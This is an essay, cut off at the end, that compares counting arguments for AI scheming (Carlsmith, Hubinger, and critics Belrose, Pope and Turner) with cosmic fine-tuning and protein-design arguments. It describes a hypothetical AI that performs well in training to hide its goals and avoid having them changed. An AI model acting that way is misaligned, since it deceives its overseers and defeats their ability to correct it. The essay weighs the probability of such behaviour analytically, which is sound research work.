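# Counting arguments for AI scheming compared with design and cosmic fine-tuning arguments

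## The counting argument for scheming and the fine-tuning argument side by side

A counting argument infers that one kind of outcome is more likely than another because there are more possible outcomes of that kind. The best-known modern example is the fine-tuning argument in cosmology and the philosophy of religion. Its premise is that only a tiny part of the range of conceivable physical constants permits life. Life-permitting constants would then be improbable by chance, which is taken to support a designer or many universes. A more recent example, from AI safety research, concerns scheming, in which an AI system performs well in training as if it were aligned (had the motives its developers intended) in order to gain power later for goals they did not intend. The premise here is that far more possible goals would give a system a reason to scheme than would make it perform well without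 scheming, and the conclusion is that a system that performs well in training may well be a schemer.

Both arguments derive a probability from the relative sizes of sets of possibilities, with little knowledge of what selected the actual one. Philosophers and physicists have disputed for decades whether this is justified. Much of that debate is relevant to the counting argument for scheming, but the count enters the two arguments at different steps, so an objection to one may not apply to the other.

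### Training, goals and scheming

The AI systems in question are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numerical weights. Developers set these weights through training rather than by hand. They repeatedly run the network on a task, score its output and alter the weights slightly in whatever direction improves the score. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which bases each change on a sample of the data. The score is commonly called reward. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses that word loosely for any feedback signal that the training process uses to calculate its changes.

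Reward shapes what a network does in training but does not determine why the network does it, so two networks with the same reward may have different goals. Carlsmith asks how far into the future a model's goals reach. He defines an episode as the period over which training actively pushes the model to produce good results. If an episode is a one-day programming task, a model that wants the program to work by evening has a within-episode goal, while a model that wants as many paperclips as possible over all time has a beyond-episode goal. Carlsmith warns that what engineers label an "episode" may be shorter than the period over which training exerts pressure, so the label alone does not show which goals are beyond-episode.

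Carlsmith gives three preconditions for scheming. The model must understand that it is a model in training and know what the training rewards. It must have a beyond-episode goal. And it must believe that earning reward now will later give it or other AI systems more power to achieve that goal. The standard story for why it would believe this is "goal-guarding": by performing well, the model may keep training from changing its goals before it can act on them. Carlsmith doubts parts of this story, because training may continue to change a model's goals however well it performs. He also assumes throughout that the models are goal-directed, meaning that they make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and he considers this a substantive assumption.

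### The strict and the hazy counting argument

Carlsmith sorts the models that would earn high reward into four classes. Imagine that training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during the episode. A "training saint" values exactly that. A "misgeneralized" model values something that nearly always coincides with it in training, such as round gold objects. A third kind of model values the reward itself. A schemer values something beyond the episode and collects coins as a means to it. What he calls the strict counting argument then runs as follows:

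1. Each of the non-schemer classes requires a fairly specific goal: the coins, something very closely correlated with the coins, or the reward.
2. A schemer can have any of a very wide range of beyond-episode goals, such as paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, provided that scheming is a good strategy for reaching them.
3. In this sense there are more schemers than non-schemers among the models that perform well in training.
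4. Other things equal, SGD should therefore be expected to produce a schemer.

People worried about AI have long made a simpler argument, that aligned goals are a narrow target and so hard to hit. Carlsmith thinks this version neglects the power of selection. He uses an example he heard from Ben Garfinkel, that people build working cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts is one. The strict counting argument grants that training selects models with high reward, and compares how many of those models are schemers with how many are not.

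The step from 3 to 4 still needs support, and Carlsmith considers two ways to provide it. Perhaps SGD is equally likely to select each individual high-reward model. Or perhaps SGD is more likely to select some models than others, but an observer who doesn't know which should still assign them equal probability. This second option applies the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when there is no reason to favour one over another.

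Carlsmith is not satisfied with spreading probability evenly over either individual models or classes of model, because one class may be more likely than another for reasons unrelated to how many models it contains. He compares the problem to guessing where a man called Bob went out to eat. In a later exchange, he gave Bob's city 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. An even spread over restaurants makes the probability that Bob ate Chinese food 1,000/1,101, or about 91 percent, while an even spread over cuisines makes it a third. But if Bob picks a cuisine first and loves Mexican food, it hardly matters that the city has ten times as many Chinese restaurants as Mexican ones.

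The number of restaurants is still some evidence about what Bob eats. Carlsmith points out that more restaurants mean more variation in quality within a cuisine. Extending this point, if Bob always goes to the best restaurant in the city, and quality varies in the same way within every cuisine, then the probability that he eats Chinese food is exactly 1,000/1,101. The count gives the right answer in that case because Bob chooses between individual restaurants rather than between cuisines. Similarly, the relevance of counting AI goals depends largely on whether training discriminates mainly between individual goals or between whole classes of model.

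Training may also be strong enough to outweigh the greater number of schemer-like goals. Carlsmith uses a made-up ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of SGD can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and he notes that the largest training runs may involve more than a million. The example shows that a huge ratio does not guarantee a schemer, but it does not show that the extra steps would remove schemers.

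The argument that moves him is looser, and he calls it the hazy counting argument:

1. There seem to be many ways in which a model could end up a schemer and still earn high reward, at least if scheming is a good strategy.
2. Without some strong further account of why training would avoid schemers, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

Here the number of goals makes scheming a serious hypothesis without fixing its probability. Carlsmith contrasts it with the idea that a model might play along in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises. That is also possible, but only one odd goal leads to it, and he would not give it significant weight merely because nobody had ruled it out. Similarly, he calls the chance that Bob ate at a Chinese restaurant "hefty" and thinks it would be strange to be confident that Bob went elsewhere. One could imitate this attitude by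 giving equal credence to the count by restaurant and the count by cuisine, which yields about 62 percent. Carlsmith offers no such formula, and he describes the hazy argument as unprincipled and informal. Overall, he estimates a chance of about 25 percent that a somewhat better-than-human model, trained by standard methods on varied long tasks, would be scheming. That estimate also reflects reasons for doubt, including that scheming requires extra reasoning, which might reduce performance.

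### The fine-tuning argument

The laws of physics contain constants that physicists must measure because no accepted theory predicts their values. Nick Bostrom counts about twenty of these free parameters in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, a chapter of his book on observation selection effects. His first example of fine-tuning is how fast the early universe expanded. If it had expanded slightly faster, no galaxies would have formed and the universe would contain only hydrogen gas, spread ever more thinly, while if it had expanded slightly more slowly, it would have collapsed soon after the big bang. Life presumably could not have evolved in either case. Other candidates are the strengths of the forces, the ratio of the electron's mass to the proton's, and the smoothness of the early universe.

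In the version that favours a designer, the argument has these steps:

1. The constants could, for all anyone knows, have had other values.
2. Only a very small part of the range of possible values permits life.
3. If nothing selected the values, no value in the range has a better claim than any other. The probability of a life-permitting value by chance is then that small part's share of the whole range.
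4. If a designer who wanted life selected the values, a life-permitting value is much less surprising.
5. An observation supports the hypothesis that makes it more probable, so the fact that the universe permits life supports design over chance.

Bostrom uses "designer" for any being, principle or mechanism outside the universe that selects its properties or makes fine-tuning probable. The designer could therefore be something other than God, such as the creative ethical principle proposed by the philosopher John Leslie. The main rival explanation replaces steps 4 and 5 with a collection of actual universes whose constants differ. If the collection is large and varied enough, at least one universe in it will probably permit life, and observers can find themselves only in one that does.

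Step 2 is an empirical claim. Bostrom thinks there is a strong case for it, but he grants that a future theory might have fewer free parameters, or only parameters on which life does not delicately depend. He also separates fine-tuning from untidiness. Physicists prefer theories with few arbitrary constants, and a theory with twenty may give them reason to look for a simpler one. But fine-tuning depends on how sensitive life is to the constants, not on how many there are, so even a theory with one constant can be fine-tuned. The argument therefore depends on the small probability in step 3 rather than on a general preference for simplicity.

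### What the arguments have in common

Up to the point at which they draw their conclusions, the two arguments take the same steps.

| Step | Scheming | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Space of possibilities | Goals with which a model would earn high reward | Values that the physical constants might have had |
| Small special region | Goals that produce good performance without scheming | Values that permit life |
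| Ignorance | Nobody knows which goals SGD tends to produce | Nobody knows what, if anything, set the constants |
| From size to probability | Most of the space is schemer-like, so a schemer is likely | Little of the space permits life, so life is unlikely by chance |

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, an online forum essay, states the general pattern: if a process draws from a space that holds many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely. The essay objects that "random" has no definite meaning until we know how the process samples, and cites a puzzle about random chords of a circle that has several equally plausible answers. In the discussion under the essay, its author still allows that such arguments provide some evidence, but says they provide less the further they are from how developers train AI systems.

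In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges criticizes counting arguments about AI by comparing them with creationist calculations of the odds against a working protein, and calls the two "logically the same argument". Gyges is arguing against the view that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, which is a much stronger thesis than Carlsmith's. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, holds this view. Gyges is right to object to treating a selective process as a random draw, but goes too far in saying the logic is the same. The creationist reasons backwards from a rare outcome, a working protein, and concludes that chance did not produce it. The pessimist about AI reasons forwards from the rarity of safe goals and concludes that a future system will not have one.

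### Measure, prior and likelihood

We can compare numbers of restaurants by counting them, but counting doesn't work for a constant that can take any value on a continuous scale, because even a very short stretch of the scale contains infinitely many values. Comparing stretches requires a measure, which is a rule that assigns sizes to sets of possibilities. The simplest measure is length. If a constant could lie anywhere between 0 and 1,000 units, and life requires a value between 500 and 501, then the life-permitting stretch is a thousandth of the total length. Treating this fraction as a probability requires assuming that the total length is finite, which is contested for the constants of physics.

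Goals raise the same difficulty. Carlsmith admits in a footnote that the space of possible goals is not well defined and that his "count" is a loose stand-in for a measure. He adds that a network on a real computer has only finitely many possible weight settings, so a literal count is available if needed. But counting settings differs from counting goals, because many settings can make a network compute the same thing. A goal that corresponds to a million settings would be counted a million times in a count of settings and only once in a count of goals.

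The prior of a hypothesis is the probability it has before one considers the evidence in question. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H once evidence E is in: multiply the prior P(H) by the likelihood P(E | H) and divide by the overall probability of the evidence, P(E). For two rival hypotheses, one can divide one result by the other. P(E) cancels, and what remains is the odds form of the rule:

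P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = (P(H₁) / P(H₂)) × (P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂))

In words, the odds after the evidence equal the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods.

### The count as a likelihood and the count as a prior

In the fine-tuning argument, the count sets the probability of life given chance. In an invented example, design has a prior probability of 1 percent and chance has 99 percent, so the prior odds of design to chance are 1:99. If life-permitting values fill one thousandth of the range, the probability of life by chance is 1/1,000. If a designer would produce a universe with life half the time, life is 500 times as likely given design as given chance. The posterior odds are then 500:99, about 5 to 1 in favour of design, which makes its probability roughly 83 percent.

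The count enters this calculation only as the likelihood of life under chance. Because that number is small and the universe contains life, chance comes out less probable than design. The count doesn't affect the prior probability of design, which has to come from somewhere else. If that prior were one in a million instead of 1 percent, the same evidence would leave the odds at about 2,000 to 1 against a designer.

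Suppose a model would earn high reward with any of 1,000 goals, 990 of them schemer-like and 10 not. Equal credence in each goal gives prior odds of 99:1 for scheming. The evidence is that the model did well in training. A model with any of these goals would have done well, so both likelihoods are 1 and the odds stay at 99:1. In the scheming argument, the count therefore sets the prior odds between two hidden kinds of model and is used to predict the more numerous kind. The strict counting argument assumes an even spread of probability over the possibilities, which is the assumption the fine-tuning argument is meant to discredit.

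Anyone can verify that the physical constants permit life, but scheming is harder to detect because a schemer tries to look like a non-schemer in every test it recognises. Suppose that 99 percent of non-schemers and 95 percent of schemers pass a behavioural test. A pass lowers the odds of scheming only from 99:1 to 95:1. If a test of the network's internal workings cleared 90 percent of non-schemers but only 10 percent of schemers, a pass would lower the odds to 11:1. While the available tests are of the weaker kind, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior, so an error in the count carries over almost in full.

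The two arguments also involve different kinds of ignorance. The chance hypothesis in cosmology is that nothing favoured life-permitting values. A defender of the fine-tuning argument can read this as implying an even spread, although that reading is open to dispute. In AI training, we know that SGD selects among models, but not what it selects for. The answer depends largely on SGD's inductive bias, which is its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Suppose each of the 10 non-schemer goals is 200 times as likely to come out of training as each of the 990 schemer-like ones. The weights are then 2,000 to 990, and the probability of scheming falls from 99 to about 33 percent. Evidence about SGD's inductive bias would therefore replace the count altogether, as Carlsmith accepts. Objections to the fine-tuning argument that concern the prior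 probability of a designer, or what a designer would want, have no counterpart in the counting argument for scheming.

Whether a count serves as a likelihood or a prior depends partly on where the calculation starts. It could start before any selection for reward, with the same 990 schemer-like goals and 1,000 others, of which only 10 lead to high reward. The prior odds of a schemer are then nearly even, at 990:1,000. High reward has a likelihood of 1 for a schemer and 1/100 for a non-schemer, so the odds afterwards are again 99:1. The scarcity of suitable goals now enters as a small likelihood, much as in cosmology, but it counts against the hypothesis that the model is a non-schemer. The counting argument still assumes an even draw over goals, whereas in the fine-tuning argument the evidence undermines the assumption of an even draw.

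An AI argument with the full structure of the fine-tuning argument would have to start from an observed rare outcome. If researchers showed that a trained model had one of the few non-schemer goals, they would have grounds to conclude that training does not make all goals equally likely, just as a finished car is evidence against random assembly. Critics of the counting argument reason this way when they point out that trained networks do well on new data, even though most functions that fit the training data would not.

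### Belrose on indifference and arguments for God

The two arguments also came up together in the debate over Carlsmith's report. Nora Belrose, head of interpretability at the AI research group EleutherAI, maintains that if the principle of indifference is invalid, the counting argument for scheming fails, whatever one thinks about the nature of goals. In a reply to Carlsmith, she wrote that she tentatively planned a philosophy essay about the principle itself, because it also matters for the simulation argument (which concludes that we may well live in a computer simulation) and for many popular arguments for the existence of God. Web searches do not turn up such an essay.

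Without the principle of indifference or a substitute for it, step 3 of the fine-tuning argument has no number for the probability of life by chance, and the strict counting argument has no prior odds. It is less clear whether the hazy counting argument also fails, since it claims only that a possibility with many routes to it deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith asked Belrose what should replace indifference. He gave the example of a town of 1,000 people, one of whom is a murderer, and asked how likely it is that the murderer is a particular man, Mortimer P. Snodgrass. Most people would be inclined to say about one in a thousand, even though the murderer wasn't chosen at random. Belrose answered that a detective who used demographic information would do better than one who suspected everyone equally. She allowed that equal suspicion can still be a sensible starting point in such a case,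 because a detective cares about individual people and so has a reason to divide the possibilities by person. She sees no comparable reason to prefer one way of dividing up an AI's possible goals.

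## The parallel argument that neural networks must overfit

If counting is a sound way to predict what training produces, it should also give the right answer to questions about neural networks that experiments have already settled. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, tried it on one such question: whether a network that fits its training data will also do well on new data. A network that does well on new data generalizes. One that fits the training data and fails elsewhere overfits. Their argument is a deliberate parody of Carlsmith's strict counting argument:

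1. To generalize, a network must compute a fairly specific function.
2. A network that overfits can do almost anything on data outside the training set.
3. In this sense, more of the networks that fit the training data overfit than generalize.
4. Other things equal, one should therefore expect SGD to produce a network that overfits.

A function here is a table that gives an output for every possible input. The conclusion that neural networks must overfit is false, since deep learning would have little practical use if trained networks worked only on their training examples. But before the rise of deep learning, many researchers expected a model with more adjustable parameters than data points to overfit. Belrose and Pope cite a 2006 textbook, *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, which illustrates the worry with polynomial curves. Infinitely many curves of high enough degree pass through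 every point in a data set, and almost all of them are useless for predicting further points.

### The count for four-digit addition

Belrose and Pope work out the numbers for an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues (2022) trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits. Each number can take 10,000 values, so there are 10,000² = 100,000,000 possible problems. The answers run from 0 to 19,998, which makes 19,999 possible sums. A function assigns one of these sums to each problem, and the 992 problems in the training set fix only 992 of the assignments:

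All functions: 19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828

Functions that fit the training set: 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

The training set rules out nearly all functions, but the number remaining still has about 430 million digits. Belrose and Pope tried to compute the share of these that would get more than half of the unseen problems right, but their software returned zero because the fraction was too small to represent. A rough estimate is possible by hand. If every remaining function is equally likely, each unseen answer has a 1/19,999 chance of being right, so a typical function gets about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million unseen problems right. The share that gets more than half right is then about 1 in 10 to the power of 185 million. Belrose and Pope say that networks trained on this problem still generalize.

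The counting argument also wrongly implies that larger networks should generalize worse, because they can compute a wider range of functions, most of them bad. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalize better than narrow ones, and never worse, if researchers adjust the starting weights and the training step size to the width.

This means that SGD is not equally likely to select each high-reward model, if "model" means a function from inputs to outputs. So the strict counting argument can't rely on equal likelihood, a possibility Carlsmith had considered.

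Belrose and Pope use an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can compute the bad functions, so those functions belong in the count and an inability to compute them doesn't explain why networks rarely overfit. Training normally minimizes a loss, a number that measures the network's errors. Goldstein's group added a term to the loss that rewarded the network for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks classified the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 percent on test data, where guessing gives 50 percent. Networks trained with ordinary SGD scored 98.5 percent on the same test. The poisoned networks also lay close to the path that ordinary training took through the space of possible weights.

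Bad networks therefore exist, and SGD passes near them without ending up at one. But Goldstein's group had to reward failure to find them, and the existence of these networks does not show how much of the weight space they fill.

### Functions, programs and weight settings

Evan Hubinger, who made a counting argument for scheming before Carlsmith did, thinks the parody counts the wrong things. His example is a set of data points on a straight line, which a model could fit by learning the line or by memorizing the points. One could argue that memorizing should win because there is only one line, whereas a memorizer can do anything away from the points. Hubinger thinks this argument wrongly assumes that there is only one way to implement the line. Many programs compute the same line, because one can take the shortest of them and add comments or other bits that do nothing.

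Suppose, for illustration, that every program is 100 bits long. A program for the line needs 20 bits and ignores the other 80, so 2⁸⁰ programs compute the line. A memorizing program needs 60 bits to store the data points and uses the other 40 to determine its output elsewhere, so there are 2⁴⁰ memorizing programs, each computing a different function. The memorizers outnumber the line by 2⁴⁰ to 1 if we count functions, but programs for the line outnumber memorizing programs by 2⁴⁰ to 1. Each bit that a program ignores doubles the number of programs that compute the same function, so counting programs has the same effect as a description-length prior, which gives less probability to functions that take more bits to write down.

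Neural networks have a similar feature to lists of instructions, in that many settings of the weights compute the same function. Alex Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, agrees that counting functions fails for this reason. He quotes a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, which said that both counting arguments "are counting the wrong things". The published version attributes the failure to the principle of indifference instead. Turner thinks a repaired argument would have to estimate what volume of the space of weights leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions.

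The repaired argument correctly favours generalization, so the parody doesn't apply to it, but that doesn't settle whether it still favours schemers. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay, argues that it does, because counting and simplicity are the same consideration. "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness", and a program that leaves the goal blank and reads whatever stray bits come next could end up with any of a great many goals, depending on those bits.

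However, if a program that leaves the goal blank also needs extra instructions for scheming, those instructions use up some of the bits that could otherwise vary. Suppose the intended goal takes 30 bits to specify, while a schemer can have any goal but needs 10 bits of extra instructions. Schemers then have 20 more free bits and outnumber non-schemers by about a million to one. If the extra instructions take 40 bits, non-schemers outnumber schemers by about a thousand to one.

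In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the transcript of a talk, Hubinger puts the extra description length of a schemer near zero. He assumes that every capable model needs the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan. A schemer can then work out what its trainers want each time it runs, which takes computing time but adds nothing to the length of its description. He accepts that the extra time counts against schemers, but he expects successful training methods to favour simplicity over speed. He does not claim to know the size of the gap in description length, which might be 10 bits (a ratio of about a thousand to one) or 10,000.

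Turner and Belrose doubt that Hubinger's argument was ever about weights or programs. Hubinger's talk compares AI models with three people who follow the Bible. Christ follows it because he wants what God wants, Luther because he wants to do whatever the Bible asks, and Pascal, who corresponds to the schemer, because he fears hell. Hubinger counts "essentially only one" Christ, more Luthers and a huge number of Pascals, since a Pascal can care about anything. Turner objected that this makes no sense as a count of weight settings, because very many settings would produce the same Christ. Belrose complained that she had seen only informal comparisons of this kind and no mathematics. Hubinger replied that he had been explaining the idea to an audience at a high level.

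The transcript partly supports both sides. The passage does count kinds of goal, but Hubinger introduces it as a first pass at how many bits it takes to specify each kind of model, then compares the description lengths of the simplest goals. So it is unfair to suggest that he thought of description length only after the parody appeared. Belrose is right, though, that Hubinger never derived the lengths.

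Turner also argues that if Hubinger's arguments concern weight settings, they cannot work yet, because Hubinger agrees that nobody understands the space of weights well enough to do the count. If they instead concern programs for an idealized computer, Turner considers them even weaker than a count of functions, which at least has something to do with neural networks. Belrose likewise wrote that she is not thinking of a prior over idealized programs when she speaks of simplicity.

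Turner's first point is correct, and it leaves the repaired argument without a numerical estimate. The second goes too far. Counting functions gives a wildly wrong answer about overfitting, while counting programs gives the right one. This is some reason to think that programs are the better stand-in for networks, although they could still give wrong answers to other questions. A commenter under *Counting arguments in AI safety* tries to avoid using a stand-in by considering every possible weight setting of an enormous language model. He expects that some fraction of the settings would yield a superintelligence, and that a vanishingly small part of these would be friendly. His claim is about the right space, but he offers it as a guess.

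Once an argument takes simplicity into account, the word "counting" may mislead. In a later discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, one commenter describes a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible value of the bias is wrong, yet an observer can be confident that the true value is close to 0.6, because the tosses make some values far more probable than others. Another commenter replies that one can still count if one multiplies each possibility by its relative probability. This is true, but the conclusion then depends on the probabilities, which cannot be worked out from a long list of possible goals alone.

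### Turner's wider complaint

In his memo, which he wrote for a retreat, Turner attacks more than the counting argument. He thinks much of the worry about AI rests on suggestive terms and loose analogies. His main example comes from *Superintelligence*, where Nick Bostrom writes that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, typically involves creating a system that seeks to maximize its reward. Turner, whose doctorate was in the theory of reinforcement learning, answers that in the most useful modern methods the reward only controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the weights, so a network can be trained this way without seeking reward. Several commenters thought this was unfair to Bostrom, because some older methods and game-playing systems do search for actions that bring high reward.

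Turner also rejects analogies between two processes unless they share a causal mechanism. He thinks the overfitting parody meets this standard, because the premise of both counting arguments is that most functions have some property, and the conclusion is that SGD will find one that has it.

Turner concludes that the counting argument provides roughly zero evidence, but he limits this conclusion to systems that developers train to predict text and then adjust lightly using human feedback. He excludes systems deliberately trained to act autonomously. When a commenter asked about very long training on outcomes in varied environments, Turner replied that this could be a very bad idea: "You train for agency, you might well get agency". Carlsmith's estimate of 25 percent is for goal-directed models trained on varied long tasks, which are much closer to the systems Turner excludes. Counting functions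 is a mistake in both cases, but Turner's optimism about lightly adjusted text predictors does not extend to the models in Carlsmith's estimate.

### Carlsmith's reply

Belrose and Pope also apply the parody to the hazy counting argument, since there seem to be "lots of ways" for a network to overfit and still do well in training. Carlsmith accepts the parallel but doesn't think it is embarrassing. He thinks someone who knew all the philosophical problems with indifference, but had seen no experiments with neural networks, should have given overfitting a hefty probability. The 2006 textbook gives this some support, since it shows that informed people took the possibility seriously.

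The two versions also differ in the size of their error, so the parody weakens the strict argument far more than the hazy one. A forecaster who followed the hazy argument and gave overfitting a probability of 70 percent would still have given generalization 30 percent. People often make errors of that size, and they are no reason to abandon a way of thinking. A forecaster who followed the strict argument and counted functions would have given generalization a probability of 1 in 10 to the power of 185 million.

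Carlsmith then returns to Bob, whose city has far more Chinese restaurants than Mexican ones. Suppose the city also has 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses, and Bob played golf last week because he likes it better than films. Someone guessing from the number of venues would have said he went to the cinema. Carlsmith doubts that this wrong guess should much change the probability that Bob ate at a Chinese restaurant, since being uncertain often means giving substantial probability to things that turn out false.

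The reply works if Bob's taste in leisure has no connection with his taste in food. But if he avoids crowds, and both the cinemas and the Chinese restaurants are crowded, then his choice of golf is evidence about where he will eat. Overfitting and scheming are connected at least in that SGD would be responsible for both, and Turner regards alignment as itself a question of generalization. Carlsmith allows for a connection of this kind. If Bob had sought out Mexican food in another city where Chinese restaurants were more common, that would be evidence of what he likes. Carlsmith therefore asks his critics to name a property that SGD favours and that networks that generalize have but schemers lack.

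One possible explanation of why networks generalize is a bias toward behaving similarly on training data and new data, but Carlsmith points out that this wouldn't rule out a schemer, which pursues the same goal on both. Another is a bias toward simplicity, which he thinks is a likely explanation. But that bias might favour schemers, since they can have simpler goals. Belrose and Pope try to rebut this with a second parody. An overfitting network could compute something very simple outside the training set, such as the same answer every time, so a preference for simplicity should produce overfitting too. Carlsmith objects that matching the training data and then switching to an unrelated rule isn't simple. The example with 100-bit programs supports him, because the memorizing program must use bits to store the data points, however simple its behaviour is elsewhere.

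Belrose and Pope briefly offer two more specific reasons to doubt that training would produce schemers. They write that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the chains of reasoning that scheming requires. They also write that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. Carlsmith does not examine these points, but they are the kind of evidence he asks for. The second is weaker than it looks because a useful model must also respond sharply to small cues, such as the word "not" in an instruction, so a general preference for smooth functions would have to be overridden in ordinary use too.

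### The CoinRun experiment

Carlsmith adds that any property his critics name should also predict when training produces other kinds of wrong goals. In 2025 and 2026, commenters under Belrose and Pope's essay discussed an example from a simple video game. Langosco and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun levels in which a coin always lay at the right-hand edge. The agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Putting the coin in random places in just a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this.

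One commenter considers this hard to reconcile with the claim that training fails to instil goals because many goals fit the training data. Astronomically many strange rules would match the randomized levels and fail on others, yet the agent learned none of them. The commenter attributes this to simplicity, since the strange rules are more complicated than "get the coin". Simplicity also explains the original failure, because "go right" was at least as simple as the intended goal and nothing in training distinguished the two while the coin was always on the right.

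Hubinger had discussed the experiment in 2022 and drawn a different lesson. He grants that moving the coin solves the problem, and his case for scheming assumes that sufficiently varied training will eventually teach a model exactly what its developers want. A schemer also understands that the developers want the coin, and to get through training it collects the coin wherever they put it. Adding levels with more coin positions would therefore not distinguish a schemer from a model that simply wants coins.

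Byrnes argues against the optimistic reading that, for a model that understands its situation, every long-term goal is compatible with success in training, because the best way to serve any such goal is to give the right answers for now. He adds that such scheming was far beyond the CoinRun agents, and he is not sure that it is a good way to think about today's best language models either. He would agree that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of catastrophe if there were independent reasons to rule out such scheming.

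The same difficulty affects all the evidence from generalization. A network that has only memorized its training data fails on new examples, so success on them is strong evidence against memorization. But a schemer would also do well on new examples, so this success is only indirect evidence about scheming, by way of what it shows about SGD's inductive bias.

Belrose and Pope nevertheless conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less". They base this on their view that there is little reason to expect scheming without the principle of indifference, and on brief remarks about inductive bias. Refuting an argument for scheming can justify so low a figure only if there is no other reason to take scheming seriously, as with Carlsmith's example of a model that plays along to win pay rises for the laboratory's staff. A commenter on Turner's memo, who largely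 agreed with him about lightly adjusted text predictors, put the probability of scheming in those systems nearer to 5 percent.

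## Biological design arguments and the reply from natural selection

Opponents of evolution used counting arguments long before anyone applied them to neural networks. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, so even a short protein has an astronomical number of possible sequences, and most of them do nothing useful. Opponents conclude that unguided nature could not have found the useful ones. Biologists' standard reply is that natural selection accumulates small improvements and that useful sequences resemble one another. If this reply also works for AI goals, it seriously weakens the counting argument for scheming.

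### Hoyle's tornado and Dembski's bound

The argument's most famous image comes from the astronomer Fred Hoyle, who thought that higher forms of life were about as likely to arise by chance as a tornado in a junkyard was to assemble a Boeing 747. He assumed that life depends on about 2,000 enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things, and gave each a probability of 1 in 10^20. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 1 in 10^40,000 chance of getting all the enzymes in one random trial. Hoyle was an atheist who wanted to show that life had come to Earth from space, but creationists later adopted the image.

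His figure is the probability of assembling a complete set of modern enzymes in a single step. Biologists don't claim that this ever happened, so the figure is not evidence against their theory.

William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design (the view that an intelligent cause best explains some features of living things), calculated an upper limit on the number of events that could have occurred in the observable universe. He multiplied its number of elementary particles, about 10⁸⁰, by the largest number of times a particle could change state in a second, 10⁴⁵, and by 10²⁵ seconds, which is far longer than the universe has existed. The product is 10¹⁵⁰. Dembski concluded that it is unreasonable to attribute an event to chance if it fits a specified pattern and its probability is below 1 in 10¹⁵⁰.

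The requirement of a pattern is essential because any particular sequence of 500 coin tosses has a probability of about 1 in 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, yet anyone who tosses a coin 500 times gets one of these sequences. Dembski therefore asks for an event that also has a short description, such as 500 heads in a row. But the bound doesn't give the probability of a protein. Someone has to calculate that first, and to refute evolution, the calculation has to include natural selection.

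### Axe's estimate for a working protein

Douglas Axe, a researcher who worked at the Biologic Institute, published an estimate in 2004 that advocates of intelligent design often cite. It is much better than Hoyle's because it rests on an experiment. *Axe (2004) and the evolution of enzyme function* (2007), an article on the blog The Panda's Thumb, describes his method and criticizes how these advocates use the estimate.

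Axe studied a part of an enzyme that protects bacteria from penicillin. The part is 153 amino acids long and folds into a definite shape. He first made a weakened version, which differed from the natural one at 22 percent of its positions and worked at 25 °C but not at 37 °C. He then randomly replaced the amino acids in four groups of ten positions, keeping the general pattern of water-attracting and water-repelling amino acids. To see which variants still worked, he exposed bacteria carrying them to a low dose of a related antibiotic. About 3 variants in 10,000 worked in two of the groups, and 1 in 100,000 worked in a third. He found none in the fourth, which put its rate below about 1 in 50,000.

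From these results, the average probability that a replacement at one position leaves the enzyme working is 0.38. For all 153 positions, the probability is 0.38¹⁵³, or about 1 in 10⁶⁴. This figure covers only sequences with the right pattern of water-attracting and water-repelling amino acids. Axe then estimated how many sequences have a suitable pattern for any folded shape, and how many shapes could do a given job, and concluded that 1 in 10⁷⁷ sequences would do that job. There are about 10¹⁹⁹ possible sequences of this length, so even on his figure about 10¹²² of them would work.

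The Panda's Thumb objects mainly to Axe's use of a weakened enzyme. Axe chose it because a sturdy natural enzyme can tolerate many changes before it fails, which hides how demanding even a low level of function is, and low-level function has to evolve first. But an enzyme that a few degrees of warming can disable will also tolerate fewer changes than a normal one. The experiment therefore shows how isolated this fragile variant is, and may exaggerate how isolated working enzymes are in general.

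The article also criticizes Axe for leaving out unrelated enzymes that break down the same antibiotics. This omission is less damaging to the figure of 1 in 10⁷⁷, which includes an allowance for other shapes, although Axe estimated that allowance and did not test it. Dembski cited Axe's work in a court case as evidence that Darwinian evolution cannot explain working proteins, but by his own bound, one such protein is not improbable enough to exclude chance. Two independent ones would be, since their combined probability is 1 in 10¹⁵⁴.

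### Random proteins that work

Axe started with a working protein and damaged it, whereas Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, searched random sequences for working proteins. They made 6 × 10¹² proteins, each with a stretch of 80 random amino acids, and attached each protein to the RNA molecule that encoded it. They then tested which proteins would bind to ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, and used the attached RNA to copy those that did.

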